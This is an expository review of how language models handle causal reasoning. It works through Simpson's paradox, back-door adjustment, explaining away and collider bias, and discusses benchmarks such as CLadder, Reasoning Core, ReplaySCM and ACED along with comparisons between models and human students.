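Half of the patients with some illness have a severe case and half have a mild one. Doctors give a treatment to 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. Among severe cases, 50% recover with the treatment and 40% without it. Among mild cases, 90% recover with it and 80% without it. For 1,000 patients, the numbers are as follows.

| | Treated | Of these, recovered | Untreated | Of these, recovered |
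|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 360 (72%) |

The treatment raises the chance of recovery by ten percentage points in both groups, yet treated patients recover less often overall. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because most of the treated patients were severe cases, who had worse prospects before treatment.

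Write Z for severity, X for treatment and Y for recovery. The arrows are Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y. Giving the treatment to everybody, whatever their condition, cuts the arrow from Z to X. The truncated product keeps P(Z) and P(Y | X, Z), and adding up over the two levels of severity gives the back-door formula:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

- With treatment: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.70
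- Without treatment: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60

The calculation for an observation differs only in that it weights the two groups by P(Z = z | X = x). Since 80% of treated patients are severe cases, this gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.58 for the treated, and the same method gives 0.72 for the untreated. Observation therefore makes the treatment look 14 points worse than no treatment, when it is actually 10 points better.

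The formula gets its name from back-door paths, which connect X to Y but begin with an arrow into X. The only one here is X ← Z → Y. Severity (Z) is a confounder, a common cause of X and Y that creates a misleading association between them. Adjusting for confounding requires a set of variables that blocks every back-door path and includes nothing that X affects.

The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose that Z is a complication that sets in after treatment, so the arrow runs from X to Z. Half the patients, chosen at random, receive the treatment, and the complication affects 80% of the treated and 20% of the untreated. The counts in the table don't change. But the treatment now causes most of the complications and there is no back-door path, so the correct interventional answers are 0.58 and 0.72. A sensible doctor would prescribe the treatment in the first story and withhold it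 in the second, even though the data are the same. To answer correctly, a model has to use the direction of the arrow as well as the percentages.

### CLadder

CLadder, the 2023 set of yes-or-no questions, was the first widely used test to give language models large numbers of such cases. Its question types span all three levels of Pearl's ladder. Clarke and colleagues list ten types, and the subject of each determines its level.

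| Question type | What it asks | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | How probable is Y overall? | Association |
| Correlation | Does observing X make Y more probable? | Association |
| Explaining away | Given an effect, does finding one cause change the probability of another? | Association |
| Average treatment effect | Does setting X make Y more probable? | Intervention |
| Back-door adjustment | Which variables must one adjust for to find the effect of X? | Intervention |
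| Collider bias | Is an association among selected cases a real effect of X? | Intervention |
| Deterministic counterfactual | Would Y have happened if X had been different, where fixed rules link the variables? | Counterfactual |
| Effect of treatment on the treated | Would those who received X have done worse without it? | Counterfactual |
| Natural direct effect | How much of X's effect bypasses an intermediate variable? | Counterfactual |
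| Natural indirect effect | How much of X's effect passes through that variable? | Counterfactual |

The tables contain enough information to answer some counterfactual questions, including the effect of treatment on the treated. Of the 500 treated patients, 58% recovered. If severity is the only confounder, the same mix of severe and mild cases would have recovered without treatment at a rate of 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.48. The treatment therefore raised their recovery rate by ten percentage points.

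CausalCoT, the prompt that came with the benchmark, has six steps. For the treatment, these would be:

1. Extract the causal graph: Z → X, Z → Y, X → Y.
2. Identify the type of question: an average treatment effect.
3. Write it formally: P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)).
4. Collect the probabilities given in the text.
5. Derive a formula that no longer contains "do", which here is the back-door formula.
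6. Calculate: 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10, so the answer is yes.

In the original tests, GPT-4 got a little over 60% right when asked directly, and CausalCoT raised this to about 70%. Older models did barely better than guessing. Replacing the nouns with invented words made essentially no difference. As Clarke and colleagues note, the original study cautioned that models "may still be far from reasoning reliably about causality". Reasoning models now regularly score above 90%, although shortcuts in the questions may account for much of that.

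Yes-or-no questions make it harder to detect when a model treats an intervention as an observation. The mistake produces a wrong answer only if confounding is strong enough to reverse the sign of the effect. Suppose doctors treated 60% of severe cases and 40% of mild ones. The observed recovery rates would then be 0.66 with treatment and 0.64 without, while the interventional rates would still be 0.70 and 0.60. The answer to "Does the treatment help?" is "yes" either way. If doctors treat a share s of severe cases and 1 − s of mild ones, the observed difference is 0.5 − 0.8s, which is negative only when s is above 62.5%. Asking for the number would reveal the mistake at any value of s except 50%, where the doctors' choices no longer depend on severity.

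### The same network, seen and set

Reasoning Core does require numerical answers. Besides the observation task from the previous section, it has a task in which somebody also sets a variable. Both tasks use the same mixture of networks and the same scoring, so a model that did well on the first and badly on the second would probably struggle with interventions in particular.

In the example of an intervention that Lacombe and colleagues print, three variables form a chain, X00 → X01 → X02. The text says that somebody imposes the value 0 on X02 and observes that X00 is 1, and it asks for the distribution of X01. Cutting the arrow into X02 makes X02 irrelevant, so the probability that X01 is 0 depends only on X00. The text gives this probability directly as 0.5. Each misreading leads to a different number:

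- A model that treats X02 as observed has to use its table. X02 takes the value 0 with probability 0.78 if X01 is 0 and 0.01 if X01 is 1, which gives 0.39 / 0.395, or about 0.99.
- A model that ignores both pieces of information gives the prior of X01, which is 0.57.

The scoring uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of each distribution from their midpoint, and with natural logarithms its maximum is about 0.69. The divergence from the truth is about 0.19 for the answer of 0.99 and about 0.002 for the answer of 0.57. Confusing seeing with doing therefore carries a heavy penalty and a rounding error almost none, as it should. But the penalty is also almost zero for the second model's failure to use the information about X00.

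For the 2026 version, Lacombe and colleagues ran GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting on 200 easy and 200 hard problems of each kind. They built the collection mainly as training material and don't compare the observation and intervention tasks in their discussion. Comparing the two could answer the question more cleanly than CLadder does, and somebody should do so with current models.

### Rung collapse

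Chang and Geng claim that models confuse setting a variable with observing it. They call this mistake "rung collapse", which means answering a question from one level of Pearl's ladder with reasoning from a lower one. For example, somebody who says that the treatment lowers the chance of recovery from 0.72 to 0.58 makes this mistake.

They tested six models on 1,360 written scenarios, each built so that the observational answer is wrong. The models' rates of rung collapse were:

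| Model | Rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.9% |

Chang and Geng conclude that the problem is structural because even the strongest models still fail sometimes. The results also support a less worrying interpretation, since the scenarios are traps and GPT-5.2 avoided 96% of them. When Chang and Geng ran Llama again on 1,101 scenarios with updated prompts, its failure rate fell to 3.8%, so most of its earlier failures may have come from the wording.

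It is also doubtful that every one of these errors was a rung collapse. For five of the six models, the rate is the same as the overall error rate, give or take a rounding difference. But a model can miss the right answer for other reasons, such as misreading the scenario. On a related set of questions, Chang and Geng sorted the errors that models refused to give up, and labelled only 31% of them rung collapse. Another 33% involved a confounder and 16% were empty claims to have checked the answer. (Overlooking a confounder is arguably the same mistake under another name, which would bring the share to about two-thirds.)

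Their experiments on correcting the errors are more informative. When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 corrected about 25% of its wrong answers but also abandoned 20% of its right ones. It corrected 78% of its wrong answers when given a critique that named the confounders and back-door paths. This was a generous test, because the critique drew on the benchmark's own explanation and hinted at which way the answer was wrong. In a later comparison, Chang and Geng wrote a second critique of the same length and tone, but without causal vocabulary. GPT-5.2 corrected 70% of its errors after the causal critique and 75% after the other, not a significant difference. The causal vocabulary helped GPT-4 Turbo slightly, with 59% of errors corrected after the causal critique and 53% after the other. GPT-5.2 could apparently already reason about interventions but had to be prompted to recheck its answers.

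Asking models for the causal graph before the answer, which is also how CausalCoT starts, raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 4.8 points and GPT-5.2's by 2.0, but lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's by 11.7. According to Chang and Geng, GPT-3.5 produced the graph mechanically and then didn't use it.

They also argue on theoretical grounds that rewarding a model for right answers can't teach it to reason about interventions, because observational reasoning that happens to reach the right answer earns the same reward. This is true of questions like the saboteur's, where both methods give the same answer. But on a question like the one about the treatment, the observational method gives the wrong answer and earns no reward. So whether the argument holds depends on which questions go into training, and it gives a good reason to include confounded ones.

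The confusion seems to be much more common when the question isn't posed as a causal one. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* describes an experiment with four models from 2026, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each received reports of correlations that didn't justify any causal conclusion, such as one between the use of AI tools and a company's results. The models held back from a causal judgement in at least 92% of cases when asked for academic scrutiny, but in only 7% to 18% when asked for practical advice. A one-sentence follow-up asking them to reconsider the causal relationships raised the second figure to between 71% and 100%.

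This experiment used only six scenarios, all about adopting generative AI. The standard was also demanding, because a response had to admit that the evidence was insufficient, name specific problems with it and suggest further checks. A consultant could give decent advice without doing all three. Still, recommending an action because of a correlation means inferring the effect of an intervention from observation alone, and the models did this routinely in one setting and hardly ever in the other.

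### When observations crowd out experiments

When a prompt contains both kinds of evidence, the model has to rely on one over the other. *Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) studied this in small models of about 26 million parameters. The models were trained from scratch, which made it possible to control all their training data.

Each artificial world has between 5 and 12 numerical variables. In the 50 test worlds, a hidden common cause makes X and Y move in opposite directions, although setting X higher raises Y. This is like the treatment example, except that nobody records the severity. The prompt gives four records and then asks a question such as "if somebody sets X to 0.5, what is Y?" An observational record lists the values of all the variables in an undisturbed world, and an interventional record lists them after somebody has set X. Xun asked about five values of X, fitted a line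 through the predictions, and checked whether it sloped upward.

| Records in the prompt | Right direction | Nearly flat | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four observational | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Two of each | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Four interventional | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The first row isn't evidence of bad reasoning, because observations alone don't determine the effect of an intervention when there is a hidden confounder, and those models had no better information. The last row is about as good as the test allows, because the records are random samples and Xun estimates that even a perfect method would get the direction wrong about 9% of the time.

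The middle row matters most, because these models had interventional evidence but often followed the observational evidence instead. They also had only two interventional records instead of four, which could explain part of the drop. To check this, Xun gave them four interventional records alongside the observational ones, and they got the direction right in 4 of 8 worlds. When Xun erased the observational records instead, they got it right in 7 of 9. The models already had the ability, and the observational records suppressed it. These samples are tiny, but erasing the observational records also raised the average slope from slightly negative to more than half of its true value, about as good as in models trained on interventional records only.

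When prompts contained observational records, the models predicted effects in the wrong direction even as Xun raised the share of interventional data in training from 0% to 100%. The predicted effects grew larger as that share increased.

Two things limit what the study shows about commercial models. First, the test models processed strings of numbers and were thousands of times smaller than the systems people use. A version with 0.93 billion parameters still predicted the wrong direction in 32% of worlds with mixed records and only 6% with interventional ones, but it mostly predicted flat lines even from good evidence. Second, the true effect was positive in all 50 worlds, and Xun found that the models generally tended to expect positive effects, which may partly explain some of the 41 successes. The study is best read as a demonstration that observations can outweigh experiments in a prompt.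 It is still an open question whether this happens in GPT-6, but it would be easy to test.

### Is it only arithmetic?

*LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) objects that CLadder's questions require calculations with probabilities, so a wrong answer may come from bad arithmetic rather than bad causal reasoning. GPT-4's trouble with long formulas, described in the previous section, shows that this objection was reasonable for the models of that time.

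Their own test uses stories without numbers. They had a model write short stories around chains of events, such as an art exhibition that leads to a wine tasting, which leads to a charity fundraiser, and then asked whether one event caused another. GPT-4o did well when the story told the events in causal order and badly when it told them in reverse. It also struggled when a story contradicted common sense, as when lack of sleep made somebody happier. Both problems mostly disappeared when GPT-4o wrote out the whole causal graph and a program read the answer off it. They returned when GPT-4o was given the graph and the story together.

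Because the test doesn't use numbers, none of these errors can be arithmetic. But it also no longer tests whether a model can distinguish observing a variable from setting it, because a story about a chain of events doesn't require the model to work out what an intervention would change. A model could identify all three arrows in the treatment example and still report 0.58.

It is better to keep the numbers and choose them well. In the treatment example, a model that answers 0.58 has almost certainly used the wrong weights, since a random slip in calculating 0.70 would rarely produce that number. A tester who works out in advance what answer each likely confusion would give, and keeps those answers far apart, can usually identify the mistake from the model's answer. The chain from Reasoning Core is an example, with 0.50, 0.57 and 0.99 as the different results.

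Contrary to the objection, interventional questions also tend to need less arithmetic than observational ones. The probability of a fault after do(E = 1) is 0.1, which the text gives directly, while the probability of a fault after seeing the light takes ten operations to calculate. In the treatment example, the interventional answer uses the prior of severity as given, while the observational answer first needs Bayes' rule to find the share of severe cases among the treated. Arithmetic is therefore a poor explanation if a model does worse on interventions than on observations of the same network.

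*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared agents (models that act over several turns) that could write and run Python with agents that had to reason from summaries of the data, using a mixture of causal questions and decisions. Code raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from 64% to 77%, barely changed Claude Opus 5.5's (83% to 86%), and lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 83% to 79%. With only 70 tasks, the smaller differences mean little. If arithmetic had been the main obstacle, code should have helped nearly every model, although the agents without code already had less arithmetic to do because they were given summaries.

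### Learning the structure by experiment

In all the fully specified questions above, the model gets a finished diagram and has to work out what an intervention would do. Scientists usually have to find the diagram first, by intervening and watching what happens. This is a different skill, and recent benchmarks suggest that a model can have one without the other.

*ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) gives a language model records of what happened when various variables were set in small worlds of yes-or-no variables. The model must write the exact rule for each variable, such as "Y is on if and only if R is off". A program then runs these rules under new interventions and checks whether they reproduce the true results. The rules involve no probability, so the only uncertainty is about what they are.

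In the version that doesn't reveal the order of the variables, GPT-5.4 was good at finding individual arrows, scoring 0.89 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of true arrows found with the share of proposed arrows that are true. But it found the complete set of arrows in only 28% of the worlds, and its rules reproduced all the results in 29%. A single missing arrow is enough to make some prediction wrong. The records also may not always contain enough information to determine the rules, since a search program that looked for rules fitting all the records met the same standard in only 54% of the worlds.

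In ReplaySCM, the experiments have already been run, whereas in ACED-Bench, by Chen and colleagues, the language model chooses them. The main part of ACED-Bench describes a failing production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, with about 25 controls. The language model has 15 experiments to find the cause and recommend a repair. A hidden causal model generates all the data, and the names of the controls give no reliable hint about what they do. A recommendation counts as a success if it achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement and the language model's explanation of the cause is mostly right.

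The best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 43% of these worlds. One of the nine kinds of world has a sign reversal like the one in the treatment example, where the data suggest moving a control in the wrong direction. GPT-6 Astra found a working repair in 56% of those and Claude Opus 5.5 in 38%, even though both could have tried the control and looked at the result.

Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in fewer than 4% of the repair worlds, but it got 96% right when Chen and colleagues asked it yes-or-no questions about named causes and effects and let it collect data to answer them. GPT-6 Astra had the opposite profile, with only 62% on those questions. Its low score may have more to do with the set-up than with its grasp of causes, because that run split the work into separate planning, coding and interpreting stages, an arrangement that also hurt GPT-6 Astra elsewhere in the benchmark. Gemini's result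 is harder to dismiss. When told which effect to look at, it could nearly always find out whether the effect was real, but it could almost never decide for itself what to test and turn the results into a repair.

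## Explaining away: how one cause lowers the probability of another

When the warning light is on, the probability of a fault is 0.337. If the operator then says that a test is running, the probability of a fault falls to 0.120, because tests also turn the light on and a fault is less needed to explain it. This effect is called explaining away, in which learning that one cause of an observed effect is present lowers the probability of another cause.

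In 10,000 occasions, the light comes on during 196 tests of a faulty machine and 1,440 tests of a sound one, so the probability of a fault when the light is on and a test is running is 196 / 1,636, or 0.120. If the operator reports that no test is running, the remaining cases with the light on are 720 faults and 360 false alarms, and the probability of a fault rises to 720 / 1,080, or 0.667.

| What the reasoner knows | Probability of a fault |
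|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.100 |
| A test is running | 0.100 |
| The light is on | 0.337 |
| The light is on and a test is running | 0.120 |
| The light is on and no test is running | 0.667 |
| A technician has forced the light on, and a test is running | 0.100 |

Faults and tests are independent, so learning about one changes the probability of the other only when someone has observed their common effect, the light. If the technician has forced the light on, learning about one leaves the probability of the other unchanged.

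A model that ignores the test will repeat 0.337, and one that treats the two causes as mutually exclusive will answer 0. The most tempting wrong answer is 0.100, which assumes that the test accounts for the light and so returns the probability of a fault to its prior. The probability stays above the prior because a lit light during a test is still weak evidence of a fault: the light comes on in 98% of tests with a fault and 80% of tests without one.

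### A logbook of lit lights

A variable with two or more separate causes, like the light in F → E ← T, is a collider. Colliders cause problems in data analysis as well as in diagnosis. Suppose the maintenance team logs every occasion when the light is on and no others. After 10,000 occasions, the log has 2,716 entries. An analyst finds a fault in 12% of the entries with a test and 67% of those without, and might well conclude that testing prevents faults. Across all 10,000 occasions, however, the fault rate is 10% with or without a test. Logging only the occasions when the light was on created the association, and a longer log would make the analyst more certain of it.

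Economists and statisticians know this as collider bias. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) treats explaining away as a special case of collider bias, and reserves the name Berkson's paradox for cases like the log, where the association comes from selection. In its example, a university admits applicants who have either high grades or a talent for sport. The two can then be negatively correlated among its students even if they are unrelated among applicants. CLadder has separate question types for explaining away and collider bias, but both use this same arithmetic.

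In the treatment example, comparing patients of equal severity removed a misleading association, but comparing only occasions when the light is on creates one. It is therefore a mistake to adjust for everything you can measure, and a model that habitually does so will reason incorrectly about colliders.

### When one cause lowers the other

Explaining away depends on how the two causes combine. Write p11 for the probability of the effect with both causes, p10 with a fault only, p01 with a test only and p00 with neither. The derivation is shortest in odds, which are the probability of a fault divided by the probability of no fault. The prior odds are 0.1 / 0.9, or 1/9. Bayes' rule multiplies them by the ratio of how probable the light is with and without a fault:

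odds(F | E = 1, T = 1) = odds(F) × p11 / p01

odds(F | E = 1, T = 0) = odds(F) × p10 / p00

For the warning light these are 1/9 × 0.98 / 0.80 = 0.136 and 1/9 × 0.90 / 0.05 = 2, which correspond to probabilities of 0.120 and 0.667. The same prior odds appear in both lines because faults and tests are independent. They cancel when we compare the lines, so a fault is less probable with a test than without one exactly when p11 / p01 is smaller than p10 / p00, or

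p11 × p00 < p10 × p01

For the light, the products are 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049 and 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. The first is smaller, so explaining away occurs. How common the causes are affects how far the probability of one falls when the other is known to be present, but not whether it falls.

The condition compares "test" with "no test", whereas the operator's remark took us from "unknown" to "test". The probability of a fault changes in the same direction either way. When we don't know whether a test is running, the probability of a fault is the average of its values with and without a test, weighted by how probable each case is given the light: 0.602 × 0.120 + 0.398 × 0.667 = 0.337. This average lies between the two values, so if learning that a test is running lowers the probability of a fault, learning that no test is running must raise it.

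### When one cause raises the other

Now suppose an engineer rewires the machine so that the light mostly indicates what a test has found. It comes on with probability 0.95 if there is a fault and a test is running, 0.10 if only one of these is true, and 0.05 if neither is. The arrows and priors stay the same.

| Fault | Test | Prior probability | Probability that the light is on | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
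| yes | yes | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.019 |
| yes | no | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.008 |
| no | yes | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.018 |
| no | no | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.036 |

When the light is on, the probability of a fault is 0.027 / 0.081, or 0.333, almost the same as with the old wiring. But with the new wiring, learning that a test is running raises it to 0.019 / 0.037, or 0.514. The products are 0.0475 and 0.01, so the inequality is reversed. Roughly speaking, once the effect is observed, learning that one cause is present makes the other less likely if each can produce the effect alone, and more likely if they need each other to produce it.

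Wellman and Henrion (1993), in *Explaining 'explaining away'*, pointed out that confirming one cause can increase belief in another, and called the property that determines the direction of the change product synergy. Druzdzel and Henrion (1993), in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*, noticed that this condition can fail when the effect has other causes that nobody has observed. Suppose half of all machines have wiring A and half wiring B, and the wiring affects the light as follows.

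| | p11 | p10 | p01 | p00 | Fault, given the light | Fault, given the light and a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.261 | 0.250 |
| Wiring B | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.109 | 0.108 |
| Wiring unknown | 0.51 | 0.205 | 0.205 | 0.095 | 0.202 | 0.217 |

The test lowers the probability of a fault under either wiring, but raises it for somebody who doesn't know the wiring. This is because a lit light during a test suggests wiring A, under which a fault and a test together are especially likely to turn the light on. The inequality still gives the right direction, but only if the tester first averages over the hidden cause, as in the last row.

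So the graph alone doesn't determine whether one cause lowers or raises the probability of the other. Schrader and colleagues nevertheless labeled the questions in QUITE by their graph, and a question counts as explaining away if the effect and a rival cause are both observed. That rule includes the rewired light and "the light is on and no test is running" with the old wiring, although the probability of the other cause goes up in both cases. The official answers are unaffected, because a solver computes them from the full tables. But a model's score on the 26 questions with this label doesn't measure how well it explains away. Measuring that would require computing each answer with and without the observation of the rival cause, then sorting the questions by the direction of the change.

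### Forty-eight students

Much of the work comparing models with people on colliders uses a task from psychology. In *Failures of explaining away and screening off* (2017), Rehder and Waldmann compared people who read a description of causal relations with people who saw samples of data. The model studies take their human baseline from one group in that research, 48 New York University undergraduates who worked from a description.

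Each student learned a small causal story about economics, the weather or society. In one story, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high socio-economic mobility. The students then answered 11 questions by moving a slider between 0 and 100, with a diagram of the story on the screen.

| Number of questions | What the student knows | What the question asks about |
|---|---|---|
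| 3 | How many of the causes are present: none, one or both | The effect |
| 2 | The other cause is present, or absent | A cause |
| 3 | The effect is present; the other cause is present, absent or unknown | A cause |
| 3 | The effect is absent; the other cause is present, absent or unknown | A cause |

The questions are underspecified because nobody told the students how common urbanisation is or how strongly it affects mobility. An answer of 40 or 70 is therefore neither right nor wrong, and only the pattern across questions is meaningful. But the direction of explaining away is reasonably clear, since the students learned that each cause can bring about the effect independently, as in the original light but not the rewired one.

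Rehder and Waldmann chose topics that undergraduates were unlikely to know much about. They also varied the stories, so that some students read that high urbanisation raises mobility and others read that it lowers mobility. Neither the topic nor the version of the story significantly affected the answers.

The students correctly judged the effect more probable when more causes were present. But they also judged one cause more probable when the other was present, even when they had no information about the effect. This is a Markov violation, because the Markov condition of Bayesian networks makes two causes independent if no arrow or common cause connects them. In the light example, hearing about a test would make somebody suspect a fault before looking at the light. Rehder and Waldmann describe the underlying bias as "rich get richer", meaning that the more parts of a scenario are present,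 the more people expect the rest to be present.

Explaining away pulls in the opposite direction, and the students did little of it. Later studies measure it with an index:

EA = P(C1 = 1 | E = 1, C2 = 0) − P(C1 = 1 | E = 1, C2 = 1)

The size of the explaining-away effect is the probability of a cause when its rival is absent, minus its probability when the rival is present. For the light, this is 0.667 − 0.120 = 0.547, but in the students' judgments it was about 0.1, or 10 points on the slider. Other experiments have also found a shortfall. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020) write in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* that people tend to explain away less than the causal structure of a situation predicts.

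### Two versions of one paper

Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, put the same questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro. Each prompt contained the whole story and one question to be answered with a single number. The preprint and the version in the proceedings of a 2025 cognitive science conference differ on which models explain away.

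| Model | Preprint | Proceedings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Strongest explaining away | Small fall when the rival cause is present, large rise when it is absent |
| Claude 3 Opus | Explains away more than people | No fall when the rival is present, large rise when it is absent |
| Gemini Pro | Fails: a present cause makes its rival more probable | Clearest fall when the rival is present, hardly any rise when it is absent |
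| GPT-3.5 | Fails in the same way | No fall when the rival is present, hardly any rise when it is absent |

The disagreement is partly about definitions. The preprint of *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* tests for explaining away using the overall slope from "rival present" to "rival absent". The proceedings version splits that slope at "rival unknown" and finds that no model fully meets the criterion on both halves.

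But the new definition can't explain how Gemini Pro went from failing to being the best of the four models, so the models' answers must have changed too. Dettki and colleagues fitted a Bayesian network to each set of answers. The fit for the students is identical in both versions of the paper, while Gemini Pro's average error drops from 27.3 points to 10.2. The sample prompts also differ. The preprint describes an absent cause as "low", the opposite of "high", while the proceedings use "normal", which sounds much more like absence. The proceedings also specify Gemini Pro 1.5, where the preprint has only "Gemini-Pro". Any of these differences could explain why the answers changed.

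The other conclusions changed with the data. In the preprint, all four models gave the two causes different strengths, which Dettki and colleagues took as a sign that the models were using their knowledge of economics or society. In the proceedings version, the models did this no more than the students did. GPT-3.5 committed Markov violations in both versions, but Gemini Pro did so only in the preprint. These models are now old and their ranking hardly matters, but it is worrying that a change of this kind was enough to reverse the result for one of the four.

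The pattern for Claude in the proceedings is also strange because its estimate rose both when it learned that the rival cause was present and when it learned that the rival was absent, compared with knowing only that the effect was present. No set of probabilities allows this, because the estimate with the rival unknown has to lie between the other two. Someone who will become more confident of a fault whatever the operator says about the test should already be more confident. The model answered each question in a separate prompt, so it could not compare its answers, and small differences may be noise. Still, the pattern is an outright error whatever the missing numbers are.

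One can go further if the model treats the two causes as interchangeable, which the fitted networks suggest was roughly the case. Let a be the answer with the rival present and b the answer with the rival absent. The answer x with the rival unknown then has to satisfy x = x × a + (1 − x) × b, so

x = b / (1 − a + b)

If a model answers 50% and 90%, its answer to the question in between must be 64% to be consistent with them. The later studies rely on the index, which leaves out that question, so they can't detect this kind of inconsistency.

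### More models and a noisy "or"

The follow-up work consists of a short workshop paper, *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025); a master's thesis, *Reasoning Strategies and Robustness in Language Models* (Dettki, 2025); and a fuller paper, *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026). It covers more than 20 models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three use the same 48 students and overlapping sets of models, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

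In the workshop paper, 27 of 30 entries had an index above zero, and 24 had a higher index than the students. Some entries are the same model at different settings of reasoning effort. Of the 29 entries besides the students in the thesis's list, 11 are GPT-5 or one of its two smaller versions. Most models also treated the causes as independent. Eight committed Markov violations when they answered directly, and most of them had smaller violations when they reasoned step by step first.

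The students' figure needs checking because the text of the workshop paper gives two values for their index, −0.00 and 0.09. The thesis gives 0.099 for the same students and the 2026 paper gives "approximately 0.1", so the zero is almost certainly an error in the text. The thesis also uses two different measures of explaining away. It defines explaining away in words as the fall in a cause's probability from "rival unknown" to "rival present", but it plots the difference between "rival absent" and "rival present". For the warning light, the first measure would be 0.217 and the second 0.547. The students' 0.099 was calculated with the plotted measure, which is also the formula in the two papers.

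To find out what the models were assuming, Dettki fitted a noisy-OR model to their answers. In a noisy-OR, each cause that is present has its own independent chance of producing the effect, and so does a background term that stands for everything the story leaves out. The effect stays away only if all of them fail:

P(E = 1 | C1, C2) = 1 − (1 − b) × (1 − m1)^C1 × (1 − m2)^C2

Here m1 and m2 are the strengths of the causes, and b, the leak, is the probability of the effect when neither cause is present. The warning light's probabilities very nearly fit a noisy-OR. With a leak of 0.05 and strengths of 0.895 for a fault and 0.789 for a test, the noisy-OR reproduces three of the four probabilities exactly and gives 0.979 instead of 0.98 for the fourth.

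A noisy-OR model always produces explaining away if both causes have nonzero strength and the effect isn't certain without them, because p10 × p01 then exceeds p11 × p00 by (1 − b) × m1 × m2. The fitted model also makes the causes independent. It therefore can't reproduce the judgments of a reasoner who commits Markov violations or who raises the probability of one cause on learning that the other is present, and it will fit such a reasoner badly.

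The fits were mostly good. Dettki predicted the answer to each of the eleven questions by fitting the noisy-OR model to the other ten, and scored the predictions with R², which is 1 when they are perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.99, and the median across models was 0.933 for direct answers and 0.941 with step-by-step reasoning. The worst score was 0.277, from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answering directly. The students scored 0.937, so their answers, taken together, were about as consistent with a single noisy-OR as those of a typical model. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people reason about colliders by loose association and models by rules.

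The students and the models differed in the fitted numbers. Dettki and colleagues summarise these by subtracting the leak from the average strength. A score of 1 means that the stated causes always produce the effect and nothing else does. The warning light would score 0.79. The students scored about 0.45, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to 1.

In the 2026 paper, Dettki and colleagues also tested whether the pattern holds when the prompt changes. They replaced words like "urbanization" with random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig", added irrelevant text, or did both, and ran every version with and without step-by-step reasoning. The irrelevant text was either filler Latin or a sentence from another story, such as one about interest rates placed in a story about weather. The irrelevant text weakened explaining away in many models and produced more Markov violations, though still fewer than among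 the students. Step-by-step reasoning mostly restored the original pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave almost the same answers in all eight conditions. People weren't tested on the altered prompts, so we don't know whether the extra text would have distracted them more or less than it did the models.

The thesis reports that reasoning stayed intact with the random strings, while the 2026 paper reports that abstraction shifted the pattern for many models. The best models were stable in both accounts, so they were probably not repeating something they had read about urbanisation. However, Dettki notes that their training may have included puzzles with meaningless names.

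### Do models explain away better than people?

Dettki concludes that most frontier models reason "more normatively" than humans, meaning closer to the rules of probability, and cites their stronger explaining away as part of the evidence. But the right size of the effect depends on numbers that the students and models were not given. The table below uses the warning light to show how much it can vary. The priors are always 0.1 and 0.2, and the last row keeps the light's strengths and changes only the leak.

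| What else can turn the light on | Fault, light on, no test | Fault, light on, test | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and each cause always works (a strict "or") | 1.000 | 0.100 | 0.900 |
| Other causes, 5% of the time | 0.667 | 0.120 | 0.547 |
| Other causes, 40% of the time | 0.206 | 0.111 | 0.095 |

All three rows apply Bayes' rule correctly. Someone who believes that the light often comes on for unrelated reasons should have an index of about 0.1, almost exactly the students' figure, because ruling out a test still leaves many explanations besides a fault. Socio-economic mobility surely has causes besides urbanisation and religion, so the students' assumption is more realistic in that story.

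A rough calculation suggests that such assumptions, about unmentioned causes and the strength of the stated ones, could account for more than half of the difference. If each cause has a prior of one half, about what the students' answers implied in the first paper, the index is 0.5 under a strict "or". With the same prior, a leak of 0.3 and strengths of 0.75, which match the students' score of 0.45, give an index of 0.20. If the two causes are equally strong, other combinations with the same score give anything from about 0.15 (a leak of 0.55 and causes that always work) to 0.39 (no leak and strengths of 0.45). The high end is unlikely, because Dettki found leaks of at least 0.15 in reasoners with weak explaining away or Markov violations, and the students had both. A leak of 0.15 or more gives an index of about 0.25 or less. So the assumptions could account for at least 0.25 of the 0.4 difference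 between the strict "or" and the students, leaving 0.15 or less to explain.

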